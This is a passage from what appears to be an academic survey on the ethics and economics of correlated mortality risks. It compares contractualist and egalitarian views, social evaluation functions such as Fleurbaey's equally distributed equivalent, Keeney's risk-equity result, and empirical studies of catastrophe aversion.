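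To adapt this to a shared disaster, suppose that on heads the second medicine raises Adam to 1 but leaves Bill at 0.8, and that on tails both boys fall to 0.65. They still suffer the loss together, but Adam's expected well-being is 0.825 and Bill's is 0.725. The medicine exposes Bill to a risk for Adam's benefit. The Principle of Full Information does not settle the case, since the medicine harms nobody on heads. But Bill has a claim against the medicine, which is stronger because he can never end up better off than Adam and may end up worse off. In Gas, the Californians are in Bill's position, because Bob Johnson keeps his leg and they get nothing.

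With gas, the fate is also shared only within California. If the gas turned toxic, forty million people would die while the rest of the country lived, which would be an enormous inequality. When Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey accept shared gambles, they consider only the participants. A catastrophe that killed everybody would leave no survivors to compare with the dead.

Even if everyone died together, they would not end up equally well off over their lives as a whole, which is what Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure. Suppose a woman of seventy and a girl of ten would each otherwise live to eighty, and each year of life counts as one unit of well-being. If both die today, the woman has had 70 units and the girl 10. If both survive, each ends up with 80. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself therefore has an objection based on inequality to a catastrophe that kills them both. This objection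 is much weaker for an egalitarian concerned only with competing claims, because survival is in the interests of both.

### Does each person's consent depend on ignorance?

In *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person* (2013), which appears in the same volume, Johann Frick replies to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve and defends ex ante justification with his Argument from the Single Person Case. He argues that the second medicine would be justifiable to either boy if that boy were the only patient, so it is justifiable to each when there are two.

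If the boys share a fate, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can agree with every step of this argument. They disagree with Frick only when one boy's good luck is the other's bad luck. Steuwer reconstructs their best reply as a point about hypothetical consent. Each boy's guardian would agree to the second medicine, but one of them, though we can't tell which, would agree only because he does not know what will happen to the boy in his care, and agreement that rests on ignorance carries little moral weight.

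Steuwer thinks the reply works only if there is already a fact that people don't know. If a hidden gene determines which boy the medicine will help, one guardian is mistaken about what is good for his charge. But if an indeterministic process decides this after Teresa has chosen, neither guardian is missing any existing fact. Even if the Californians in Water knew everything about themselves, each would still rather accept a one in forty million risk of death than lose a little finger. Steuwer holds that in such cases ignorance does not undermine people's consent and that Frick's argument stands.

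This weakens the appeal to fully informed guardians, since no guardian could know the result of a truly indeterministic toss. It weakens the Principle of Full Information less. Teresa can still reason that the first medicine will have been the better choice whether the coin lands heads or tails. To resist this, Steuwer has to say that a boy who ends up at 0.65 after a real chance of full sight has a weaker complaint than one who was bound to end up there. He says this about people who lose a lottery. If he is right, Teresa's verdict in the case of certainty doesn't apply to the toss. Water is not a direct counterexample to the principle either, because its risks are independent and there is a 37 per cent chance that the chemical kills nobody.

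The distinction between chance and ignorance matters differently when people share a fate. Suppose that the second medicine comes from a single batch that is already either good or defective, and that Teresa thinks the two equally likely. Both guardians agree to it out of ignorance, but the boys' interests don't conflict, so fully informed guardians would give the same advice. If Teresa can test the batch first, she can give both boys the second medicine if it is good and the first if it isn't, which raises each boy's expected well-being to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8, or 0.9. When the boys' fates are opposed, a test showing which of them would do badly wouldn't help her, because she would choose the first medicine whatever the result.

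Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also doubt that respect for autonomy requires Teresa to defer to Adam and Bill if they are adults who both ask for the second medicine. This is partly because the request is imperfectly informed, and partly because autonomy covers only choices that a person has a right to make, and the medicines belong to Teresa. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that the answer could be different if she were the agent of both men. Doctors who advise individual women about mammograms are closer to being agents, but a public task force also has a duty to distribute health fairly, so it should not treat a marginal expected benefit for each woman as decisive.

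### Shared gambles that nobody should want

If the shared toss leaves both boys at either 1 or 0.55, each boy's expected well-being is 0.775, which is worse than the 0.8 he could have for certain. The Principle of Full Information still doesn't settle the choice, because if the coin lands heads, Teresa would be glad she chose the gamble. The boys also end up equally well off, so neither can complain of inequality.

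An egalitarian can still object that the gamble is bad for each boy. Otsuka and Voorhoeve insist that sensible egalitarians care about improving people's lives as well as about equality, since otherwise they would have no reason to prefer that everyone be well off rather than equally badly off. Ex ante Pareto, which they don't dispute in this case, rules the gamble out. But a utilitarian or an ex ante contractualist would also reject it, for much the same reason. If the same toss left one boy at 1 and the other at 0.55, the egalitarian could also object that one boy ends up worse off than the other.

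Without that second complaint, the egalitarian's verdict depends on whether the gamble raises each person's expected well-being. In the case of the ten patients, the shared treatment gives each of them an expected well-being of 10(1 − p), where p is the chance that it kills them all. This is higher than 8 if p is below 20 per cent. A 19 per cent chance that everyone dies would therefore be acceptable, even with ten million patients instead of ten. Anyone who finds that hard to believe may think that the scale makes a paralysed leg too bad or death not bad enough. If the scale is right, the objection must rest on something other than equality.

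In *Hypothetical Choice, Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Hyams argues that a disadvantage resulting from an unchosen risk is worse if the person would have declined that risk. If disadvantage means being worse off than someone else, this argument doesn't apply to Adam and Bill, because the shared toss always leaves them equally well off. It does apply to the girl who dies at ten alongside a woman of seventy. Over her whole life she is far worse off than the woman, and on Hyams's view that is worse still if she would have refused the gamble that killed them.

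## Which social evaluation functions respond to correlation?

Egalitarians can judge independent risks by valuing each possible outcome and averaging the values. This procedure is a social evaluation function, which assigns a number to every risky option so that we can rank them. A simpler one is the average of everyone's expected well-being.

Contractualists compare complaints instead of calculating an overall value. Social evaluation functions are still useful here, because their formulas show exactly which assumption makes correlation matter.

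### A test for two people

Many of these functions assign each possible outcome a value, F, and then average those values, weighting each by the outcome's probability. We can use a short calculation to check whether correlation affects the result.

Let Ann's risk of death be a and Ben's b, and let q be the chance that both die. The chance that only Ann dies is then a − q, the chance that only Ben dies is b − q, and the chance that both live is 1 − a − b + q. The expected value is

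q × F(both die) + (a − q) × F(only Ann dies) + (b − q) × F(only Ben dies) + (1 − a − b + q) × F(both live)

If we collect the terms that contain q, this becomes a constant plus q × D, where

D = F(both die) + F(both live) − F(only Ann dies) − F(only Ben dies)

Once we fix Ann's risk and Ben's risk, correlation can change only q. If D is positive, the option becomes better as Ann and Ben become more likely to die together. If D is negative, it becomes worse, and if D is zero, correlation makes no difference.

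D is also the value of saving Ann if Ben lives, minus the value of saving her if he dies. It is zero when saving her is worth the same in either case. F is then additive, meaning it is the sum of one number that depends only on Ann's fate and another that depends only on Ben's. In a larger population, we can apply the test to each pair while holding everyone else's fate fixed. If D is zero for every pair, whatever happens to the others, F is additive across the whole population and no pattern of correlation can affect its expected value.

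Steuwer's principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss requires D to be zero for people who have the same amount to lose. When we counted one death as a loss of 10 and two deaths as a loss of 15, in the spirit of Tadros's view, D was −15 + 0 + 10 + 10, or 5, which is why the toss that kills both or neither came out easiest to justify.

### Six functions and one pair of risks

Suppose again that Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of dying tonight, and count life as 1 and death as 0. We can compare six functions across the three patterns, in which q is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

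Average utility is the mean of the two people's well-being. Prioritarian functions apply a concave function to well-being, such as the square root, which rises more slowly at higher levels. Ex ante prioritarianism takes the square root of each person's expected well-being. Additive ex post prioritarianism takes the square root of each person's final well-being in each outcome, then averages over outcomes.

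Ex post maximin values each outcome at the well-being of whoever is worst off in it. The equally distributed equivalent values an outcome at the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) recommends it for evaluating risk. The last function depends only on the number of deaths, which it squares, so two deaths are four times as bad as one.

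| Function | Die together | Independent | Exactly one dies | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Additive ex post prioritarianism (square root) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ex ante prioritarianism (square root) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | does not apply |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent (square root) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ex post maximin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
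| Minus the expected square of deaths | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the functions use different scales.

Ex ante prioritarianism has no D because it does not assign values to final outcomes. It depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected well-being, which q does not affect. The other five functions all value final outcomes, but they respond differently to correlation. A higher chance that Ann and Ben share the same fate makes no difference under average utility and additive ex post prioritarianism, is better under the equally distributed equivalent and maximin, and is worse under the squared number of deaths. So knowing only that a theory is ex post does not tell us whether correlation matters to it, or in which direction.

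Of the six functions, maximin is the closest to the ex post contractualism of the earlier sections. Its value here is the chance that nobody dies, which is one minus the worst-off person's chance of death under Ex Post Discounting. Maximin is lenient towards shared risks for the same reason that Ex Post Discounting is.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare cost-benefit analysis with several utilitarian and prioritarian functions. The ex post functions among them all have the form

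expected value of h(g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ))

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are each person's well-being in an outcome. The inner function, g, adjusts each person's well-being separately, and the outer function, h, adjusts the total.

A concave g gives priority to the worse off. But if h is a straight line, correlation makes no difference no matter how concave g is, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Additive ex post prioritarianism therefore has the same value in all three patterns. Correlation is also irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the amounts of money each person would consider equivalent to the change in her own prospects.

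If h is curved, correlation does matter. When Ann and Ben have the same amount to lose, the total if one of them dies is halfway between the total if both live and the total if both die. D is then the sum of h at those last two totals, minus twice h at their midpoint. D is positive if h is convex (curves upwards) and negative if h is concave.

In an example from Adler and colleagues, Joe, Jane and Sally are equally wealthy, and h is the logarithm, which is concave. Each contributes 10 to the total if alive and 5 if dead, since the dead leave bequests. There is a one in four chance of an event that will kill Joe unless a policy saves him. If Jane and Sally would also die, saving Joe raises the total from 15 to 20. If they would survive, saving him raises it from 25 to 30. The policy is worth ¼ × (ln 20 − ln 15), or about 0.072, in the first case and ¼ × (ln 30 − ln 25), or about 0.046, in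 the second. Joe's risk falls from 25 per cent to zero in both cases, but the reduction is worth over 50 per cent more if the others would die. An agency using this function would therefore need to know who else would die with a person before it could value a reduction in that person's risk.

Adler and colleagues prove that if everyone is equally wealthy, a strictly concave h produces catastrophe aversion, meaning that between policies with the same expected number of deaths, the function favours the one with the narrower spread in the number who die. Fleurbaey's function is not catastrophe averse, because its h is linear if the underlying view is utilitarian and convex if the view is prioritarian. In the square-root version for two people, h squares half the total, which is convex, so D is positive.

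An earlier article on life-or-death prospects by Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey (2012) seems at first to complicate this. According to Adler and colleagues, Bovens and Fleurbaey assume that people's risks are independent, and find that preferring to equalise those risks goes with tolerating a wider spread in the number of deaths. For example, if Ann is certain to die and Ben is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of them lives, there may be none, one or two. Ex ante prioritarianism scores the first arrangement at 0.5 and the second at 0.71, so it favours the second, which has the wider spread.

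But it does so only because Ann's and Ben's risks have become equal. If we then replace their separate tosses with a single toss that kills both or neither, the spread widens again but the value stays at 0.71. The test with D avoids this confusion because it holds each person's risk fixed.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto and maximises expected social value must use a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, so correlation between risks can't affect their evaluation. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off must therefore give up ex ante Pareto or stop maximising expected social value.

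To see why, suppose we replace Ann's and Ben's separate tosses with a single toss that kills both or neither. Neither has a self-interested reason to mind the change. If society must be indifferent whenever every individual is, the change cannot affect expected social value, so D must be zero.

The theorem also rules out some functions whose D is zero, such as additive ex post prioritarianism, which can rank a gamble as worse even when it is better for everyone in expectation, as it did with the second medicine. This disagreement disappears when life and death are the only possible levels, because taking square roots of just two levels changes the scale but not the ranking.

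*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2020) describes how economists have adopted each solution. Peter Diamond gave up the assumption that we should evaluate society's prospects by expected utility, to allow for fairness in people's chances. Fleurbaey weakens the Pareto principle.

If we follow Diamond and care only about how equal people's prospects are, correlation remains irrelevant. Fleurbaey thinks this leads to irrational choices. He imagines that climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. If everyone has a good enough chance of being among the winners, nobody's expected well-being falls, and ex ante egalitarianism counts climate change as harmless. Yet an ex ante egalitarian knows that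 she will consider the result a disaster, whichever scenario comes about. Her function cannot take into account the negative correlation between the two groups' prospects.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey starts from a measure that Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson developed for the study of inequality. For an outcome in which n people have well-being u₁ to uₙ, the equally distributed equivalent is

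e = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n)

where φ is a concave function, such as the square root, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. If Ann lives and Ben dies, the average of their square roots is 0.5, and squaring this gives 0.25. The outcome is therefore exactly as good as one in which both have a life at 0.25. To evaluate a risky option, we calculate e for each possible outcome and take the expected value.

The last operation, φ⁻¹, distinguishes this function from additive ex post prioritarianism. The two medicines for Adam and Bill illustrate the difference. The first medicine leaves each boy at 0.8, while the second leaves each at either 1 or 0.65. When the boys' fates are opposed, so that one ends up at 1 and the other at 0.65, the square root gives an equivalent of about 0.816. This is more than 0.8, so the square root is not concave enough to support the verdict that Teresa should choose the first medicine.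 A more concave function, φ(u) = −1/u, does support it, because the equivalent is then about 0.788.

| | Opposite fates | Separate tosses | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second medicine | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.825 |

Under a shared fate, both boys have 1 or both have 0.65, so φ⁻¹ reverses φ and the option's value equals each boy's expected well-being. Teresa should then choose the second medicine. She should also choose it, by a narrow margin, with separate tosses, a case the Principle of Full Information could not settle. Additive ex post prioritarianism with the same φ would reject the second medicine in all three columns.

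Fleurbaey derives his formula from three requirements. The first is dominance, which means that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. This is closely related to the Principle of Full Information. The second is that, when there is no risk, an option is better if it is better for everyone. The third is that, if everyone is sure to end up equally well off, even if the level is uncertain, we should rank options by people's expected well-being, because the whole population is then like one person taking a risk.

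In the derivation, we replace each outcome of any risky option with an equally good one in which everybody has the same well-being, e. By dominance, the new option is as good as the old one. Everyone now has the same well-being in each state, so the final requirement lets us rank the new option by its expected well-being, which is the expected value of e.

Average utility meets all three requirements too, since e can be the average. So the requirements alone don't make correlation matter, but they do if we add the judgement that an unequal outcome is worse than an equal one with the same total. If one of Ann and Ben lives and the other dies, that judgement makes e less than 0.5, whichever of them survives, so D = 1 − 2e is positive. Anyone who accepts the requirements and this judgement therefore has to prefer that Ann and Ben live or die together.

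Fleurbaey draws this conclusion himself. He considers a hazard that threatens two members of a larger population, each with an even chance of dying if it strikes. With a strictly concave φ, preventing the hazard is most important if it would kill exactly one of them, less important if their risks are independent, and least important if it would kill both or neither. He finds it intuitive that a hazard sure to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may spare everybody. He admits that preferring a hazard that kills everyone or no one over independent risks is less intuitive, but he attributes our resistance to a fear for future generations, whom his framework already counts.

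### How much leniency?

Ex Post Discounting gave the worst-off Californian a complaint of 10 in Wheel and 0.00000025 in Gas. The equally distributed equivalent makes far less difference between these two cases. Suppose that life counts as 1 and death as 0, and that a disaster which kills a fraction f of the population has a probability of p/f, so that each person's risk is p. With the square root, an outcome in which a fraction f dies is worth (1 − f)². The expected loss is therefore

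(p/f) × (1 − (1 − f)²) = p × (2 − f)

If the disaster kills one person in a huge population, f is almost zero and the loss is about 2p. If it kills everyone, the loss is p. So a death in a universal catastrophe counts for half as much as a death on its own. Small independent risks in a large population also give a loss of about 2p, because nearly the same small fraction of people will die whatever happens.

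Forty million Californians are about 0.5 per cent of a world population of eight billion, so the loss in Gas is about 1.995p, compared with 2p in Wheel. An egalitarian who uses this function would have almost as much reason to prevent the gas release as to stop the wheel. The leniency is large only when a disaster kills a large share of the population being evaluated. It also depends on how strongly we dislike inequality. If we replace the square root with the tenth root, a death in a universal catastrophe counts for only a tenth as much as a death on its own.

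A difference in age also reduces the leniency. With the square root, D is about 1.7 years for the woman of seventy and the girl of ten, but about 16.7 years for two girls of ten. This function still ranks it better for the woman and the girl to live or die together than to face independent risks of the same size. The benefit is small because the woman has only ten years to lose, so whether she dies makes little difference to the value of saving the girl.

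Fleurbaey also describes a family of functions that weight people by rank, with the largest weight on whoever is worst off. Suppose the worse-off of Ann and Ben has a weight of two thirds and the better-off one third. The value is 0.5 if they share a fate, about 0.42 if their risks are independent and about 0.33 if exactly one of them dies. D is one third, so these functions also favour correlation.

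Rank-weighted functions have the advantage of respecting people's expected well-being more often. They do so whenever people's relative positions are the same in every outcome, not only when everyone ends up equal. For example, if Ann will be better off than Ben whatever happens, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. A risk that could reverse their positions is different, because it also changes which of them has the larger weight.

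### People who face no risk

Any function that responds to correlation has to consider people together, and this creates a difficulty about people whom a decision does not affect. Fleurbaey constructs an example in which Ann and Ben can each have 2 for certain. Alternatively, Ann can gamble alone, or they can gamble together, on the toss of a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 2 |
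| Ann gambles alone | Ann 4.01, Ben 2 | Ann 0.01, Ben 2 |
| Both gamble | Ann 2.99, Ben 2.99 | Ann 0.99, Ben 0.99 |

Suppose that people who share a risk may take it if it raises their expected well-being and affects no one else. Ann's gamble raises her expected well-being from 2 to 2.01 and does not affect Ben, so it is better than no gamble. The joint gamble lowers expected well-being to 1.99 for both of them, so it is worse than no gamble. Ann's gamble is therefore better than the joint one.

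But an egalitarian will usually prefer two people at 2.99 to one at 4.01 and another at 2, and two people at 0.99 to one at 0.01 and another at 2. (If her aversion to inequality is very slight, we can make the hundredths smaller until she agrees.) The joint gamble then has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by dominance it is better than Ann's, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

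Fleurbaey proves that if we accept dominance and the principle about unaffected people, we must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, at least when the sums differ. This is essentially Harsanyi's conclusion, derived from a much weaker Pareto principle. Ranking options this way would make correlation irrelevant again. Fleurbaey calls the result "a quite serious challenge", both to his own approach and to inequality aversion in general.

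If we include the dead, who are the only people who face no risk, the value of a risk to people now alive may depend on how well their ancestors lived. Including them can also change how we evaluate a universal catastrophe. Suppose that for every person alive today, nine people have died after full lives. An event that killed everyone alive would then affect only a tenth of the people counted. With the square root, the loss would be 1.9p instead of p, and the leniency towards a shared fate would nearly disappear.

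We could avoid this by counting only present and future people, but our evaluation would then change as people died. Fleurbaey regards this as a deep failure of rationality, though he expects it to cause little trouble in practice. He also defends including past generations. On the rank-weighted functions, later generations may take any risks as long as they are sure to remain better off than their ancestors. A problem arises only if they might end up worse off, which he thinks is a reasonable concern because it resembles familiar principles of sustainability.

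That defence works better for risks to income than for risks of death. A generation that gambles with part of its wealth may still be sure to live better than its ancestors. But a girl who dies at ten will probably have been worse off than most people who lived before her, even if her whole generation dies with her.

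## Is one great disaster worse than many small accidents?

Of the six functions applied to Ann and Ben, only the squared number of deaths gave a worse result if they died together. Safety regulators have often also considered it worse for people to die together. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed more willing to accept a large toll from many small accidents than a smaller toll from rare, severe ones. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) ask whether people have this preference and whether society should.

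They define catastrophe aversion by how much each further death matters. Let f(d) be the value of an outcome in which d people die. If each further death makes the outcome worse by at least as much as the one before, f is concave. One distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another with the same average if no concave f ranks it higher. A person is catastrophe averse if they mind the second death more than the first, catastrophe accepting if they mind it less, and neutral if they count all deaths equally. A more catastrophic distribution always has a greater variance, but a greater variance doesn't always make a distribution more catastrophic.

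### Equal risks and a wider spread

Regulators also care about risk equity, the equality of individual risks. A policy improves risk equity if it shifts some risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one without making the second person more exposed than the first. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for risk equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion when people's risks are independent.

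Suppose Ann has a 0.2 chance of dying and Ben a 0.4 chance, and a policy can give each of them a 0.3 chance instead.

| | Ann 0.2, Ben 0.4, independent | Both 0.3, independent | Both 0.3, never both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Exactly one dies | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Neither dies | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Expected deaths | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two columns illustrate Keeney's result. When risks are independent, the chance that both people die is the product of their individual risks, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Equalising the risks therefore raises the chance of two deaths from 0.08 to 0.09. Since the expected number of deaths stays at 0.6, the chance of no deaths has to rise by the same amount. The value of the policy changes by

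0.01 × (f(2) + f(0) − 2f(1))

The expression in brackets is D from the two-person test, and D is negative for anyone who is catastrophe averse. So someone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and always favours equalising independent risks must be catastrophe accepting.

A planner can avoid this conclusion by valuing equal risks separately from the death toll. Keeney and Winkler's (1985) *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* includes both considerations and the equality of the final outcome in one utility function. Such a planner must still trade off equal risks against the death toll.

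Contractualists have a reason to favour equal risks that does not depend on totals. If death counts as a burden of 10, Ben's ex ante expected burden is 4 under the unequal arrangement, whereas nobody's exceeds 3 under the equal one. Ex Post Discounting also favours equal risks, but only narrowly. The chance of death for whoever turns out worst off falls from 0.52 to 0.51, so the strongest complaint falls from 5.2 to 5.1, while the second worst-off person's complaint rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Both views therefore favour the slightly more catastrophic arrangement, unless an ex post contractualist adds the complaints together, which makes the two arrangements tie at 6.

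### When risks are not independent

In the table's last column, Ann and Ben still have equal risks, but they can never both die. This could be done with a single lottery in which Ann dies with probability 0.3, Ben dies with probability 0.3 and nobody dies with probability 0.4. This arrangement is more equitable and less catastrophic than the original one. Equality therefore does not conflict with catastrophe aversion if a policy can also change how the risks are correlated.

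Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work out when the conflict remains. They first hold two people's individual risks of death fixed and vary only the correlation between them. Raising the correlation is then equivalent to raising the chance that both die, making the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, and increasing its variance.

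Next, they let a policy change the individual risks and the correlation together. Suppose the risks start out independent, at a for Ann and at a higher level b for Ben, and the policy moves an amount δ from Ben to Ann. The result is more catastrophic if and only if the new correlation is above

−δ(b − a − δ) / √((a + δ)(1 − a − δ)(b − δ)(1 − b + δ))

With risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and a shift of 0.1, this threshold is −0.01/0.21, or about −0.05. A slight tendency for one person to survive when the other dies is enough to cancel the effect of equalising the risks. Bernard and colleagues prove that Keeney's result holds whenever the correlation stays the same or rises, whatever its initial level.

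New technology may well raise this question. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, a better navigation system makes up for differences in driving skill, so drivers' risks become more equal. But a software bug could make every car that uses the system crash on the same day. So the technology would increase both risk equity and the chance of a disaster.

With more than two people, the distribution of deaths is most catastrophic when the risks coincide as far as possible. If everyone faces the same risk, this means that either everyone dies or nobody does. The distribution is least catastrophic when the possible death tolls differ by at most one. For the forty million Californians, Gas is therefore the most catastrophic pattern and Wheel the least.

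Between these extremes, a higher chance that everyone dies no longer guarantees a more catastrophic distribution. Bernard and colleagues compare two hazards that each threaten three people and kill 1.8 on average. The first has a 60 per cent chance of killing one person and a 40 per cent chance of killing all three. The second has a 20 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 60 per cent chance of killing two and a 20 per cent chance of killing all three. Although the first hazard is twice as likely to kill everyone, the two have the same variance. Neither is more catastrophic than the other, and two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which is worse.

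Measuring the correlation between every pair of risks is not enough either, because a regulator who did only that could miss a change in the chance of the worst outcome. In a simplified version of another of their examples, Ann has a one in four risk of death, Ben three in four and Carl one in two, all independent. The chance that all three die is about 9 per cent. Under a new policy, separate coin tosses decide whether Ann and Ben die, and Carl dies if exactly one of them does. Everyone's risk is now one half and every pair of risks is still uncorrelated, but all three can no longer die together. The variance in the number of deaths has nevertheless risen from 0.625 to 0.75, as Keeney's result would lead us to expect.

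Keeney's result extends to larger groups if shifting risk between two people leaves the pattern of everyone else's risks unchanged. Bernard and colleagues show that if the policy can also rearrange the other risks, we cannot say in general whether the death toll in a large enough population becomes more or less variable.

### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich list nineteen results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. But some of the thirteen are weaker evidence than this count suggests.

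Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine that a disease threatens a hundred islanders and that serum is limited. If every islander receives a small dose, each has an independent 10 per cent risk of death. If only the fifty northerners receive the serum, their risk is 5 per cent and the southerners' is 15 per cent. The expected number of deaths is ten either way. All but one respondent chose to share the serum equally, which Rheinberger and Treich count as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths varies more under that option. However, the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 when everyone receives the serum and 2.96 when only the northerners do. It is much more likely that respondents were reacting to the unequal risks. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen.

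Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested a choice much like the one between Wheel and Guns. Either one member of a group of a hundred, not yet identified, is certain to die, or each member faces an independent one-in-a-hundred risk of death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents approved of the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

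Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse, though people who reject the statement might think the two equally bad. A further question, about how to spend a safety budget, avoids this ambiguity, and only 23 per cent preferred to reduce large accidents. But the question about the 25 to 30 deaths fixed the total, so it tested whether people think it matters that the deaths happen in the same event, not whether they would accept a less predictable total.

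A study can isolate the effect of a shared fate only if it keeps each person's risk the same. Another of Keller and Sarin's scenarios does this with miners trapped in two places. Rescuers can either save the miners in one place, chosen at random, or attempt a rescue that is equally likely to save everyone or no one. Most respondents chose to attempt to save everyone.

A newer experiment found no such majority. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, asked 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam to choose between risks to two groups of equal size. In a typical question, people would live for forty years unless a harm shortened their lives to thirty. One option would harm exactly one group, with each group equally likely to be harmed. The other had an even chance of harming both groups or neither. Participants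 chose to have exactly one group harmed 52.7 per cent of the time, and they were polarised, with many consistently favouring one option or the other.

The same participants agreed far more about equal chances. In 82 per cent of choices, they preferred giving both groups an even chance of the harm to deciding in advance which group would suffer it. Attema and colleagues report that Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2020) interviewed a representative sample of the Spanish population and found the opposite of Keller and Sarin's result for health. Their respondents were less averse to unequal outcomes than to risk for the group as a whole.

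### Preferences and complaints

These studies mostly asked people what they would prefer or choose. Yeo objects in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* that a preference is not a moral judgement. Someone might prefer not to take an option she believes is morally required, for example because she is squeamish about what could follow.

Yeo therefore asked people what they were morally required or permitted to do. In one scenario, a ship's captain finds fifty people stranded on an island in a storm. She can attempt a rescue that has a 90 per cent chance of saving them all and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody, or save forty-five for certain, chosen by lottery. Each person has a 90 per cent chance of survival either way. In another version, the chance of saving everyone is 10 per cent, and the certain rescue saves five. A second scenario offers the same choices between ways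 of dispersing a toxic gas in a factory.

In both scenarios, the least popular answer was that the agent must take the certain option. Many people thought she must take the gamble, and many others thought she could do either. The evidence is tentative, because only 201 of the 400 participants gave usable answers and the differences were not statistically significant. Still, it provides little support for the idea that people generally think it is wrong to gamble with everyone's life.

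Wording can also affect the results. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens six hundred people. One programme saves two hundred of them, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, but when it mentioned deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The people at risk have the same objections to a programme however it is worded, so at least one set of answers is a poor guide to the strength of their complaints. Yeo notes an explanation by David Mandel, who thinks people read "two hundred will be saved" as "at least two hundred". Mandel found that the effect disappears when the description specifies what happens to all six hundred.

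Even a stable preference can have several causes. In an experiment on road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that people weighed an accident with d deaths as d^0.84, so an accident that killed 100 people would count about as much as 48 accidents that each killed one person. The respondents may have thought that further deaths matter less, or they may have been unable to feel the difference between large numbers, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Some participants gave a different explanation, saying that they would hold a planner responsible for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random event.

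Respondents to surveys like these are asked to choose as a planner, who is free to consider totals, rather than as one exposed person. Someone who gambles on saving all the miners may believe that those left behind would have a complaint, or may just like the even chance that nobody dies, and we can't tell which from her answer. The surveys are more useful as a check on philosophers' claims about what is intuitive. Fleurbaey, for example, concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills everyone or no one to independent risks. Nearly half of the choices in Rotterdam favoured a shared fate over opposite ones, so that preference is at least not eccentric.

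### Reasons to fear the larger disaster

There may be good reasons for catastrophe aversion even if most people don't have it. For example, the US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, the chance that both die is one in a million if they fly together and one in a trillion if they fly separately. Flying separately makes neither leader safer, but it protects the government, and citizens have a personal interest in that because they depend on its protection and services.

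The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a similar priority on a larger scale. Rheinberger and Treich describe his comparison of three environmental problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population. The second has an even chance of killing 400 people, and the third is certain to kill 200. All three have an expected toll of 200 deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because he thinks the social cost of losing 200 million people is much more than a million times that of losing 200.

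The extra harm plausibly comes in part from the collapse of institutions. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still operate after a large asteroid collision. A survivor could complain on her own behalf about living without courts, hospitals or a reliable supply of food. But on the ex ante view, that prospect may add only a little to each person's complaint.

Suppose there are 300 million Americans with equal risks, death is a loss of 10, and each survivor of Sunstein's first problem would lose 4. Each person's expected loss from death is ⅔ × 10 millionths, or 6.7 millionths, and her expected loss from surviving in a ruined country is ⅓ × 4 millionths, or 1.3 millionths. Her complaint is therefore a fifth stronger than it would be if the third problem killed two hundred people at random. This is a reason for some catastrophe aversion, but adding up everyone's losses would make the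 disaster only 1.2 million times as bad as two hundred deaths. Sunstein needs a much larger loss per survivor, or a loss that falls on nobody in particular.

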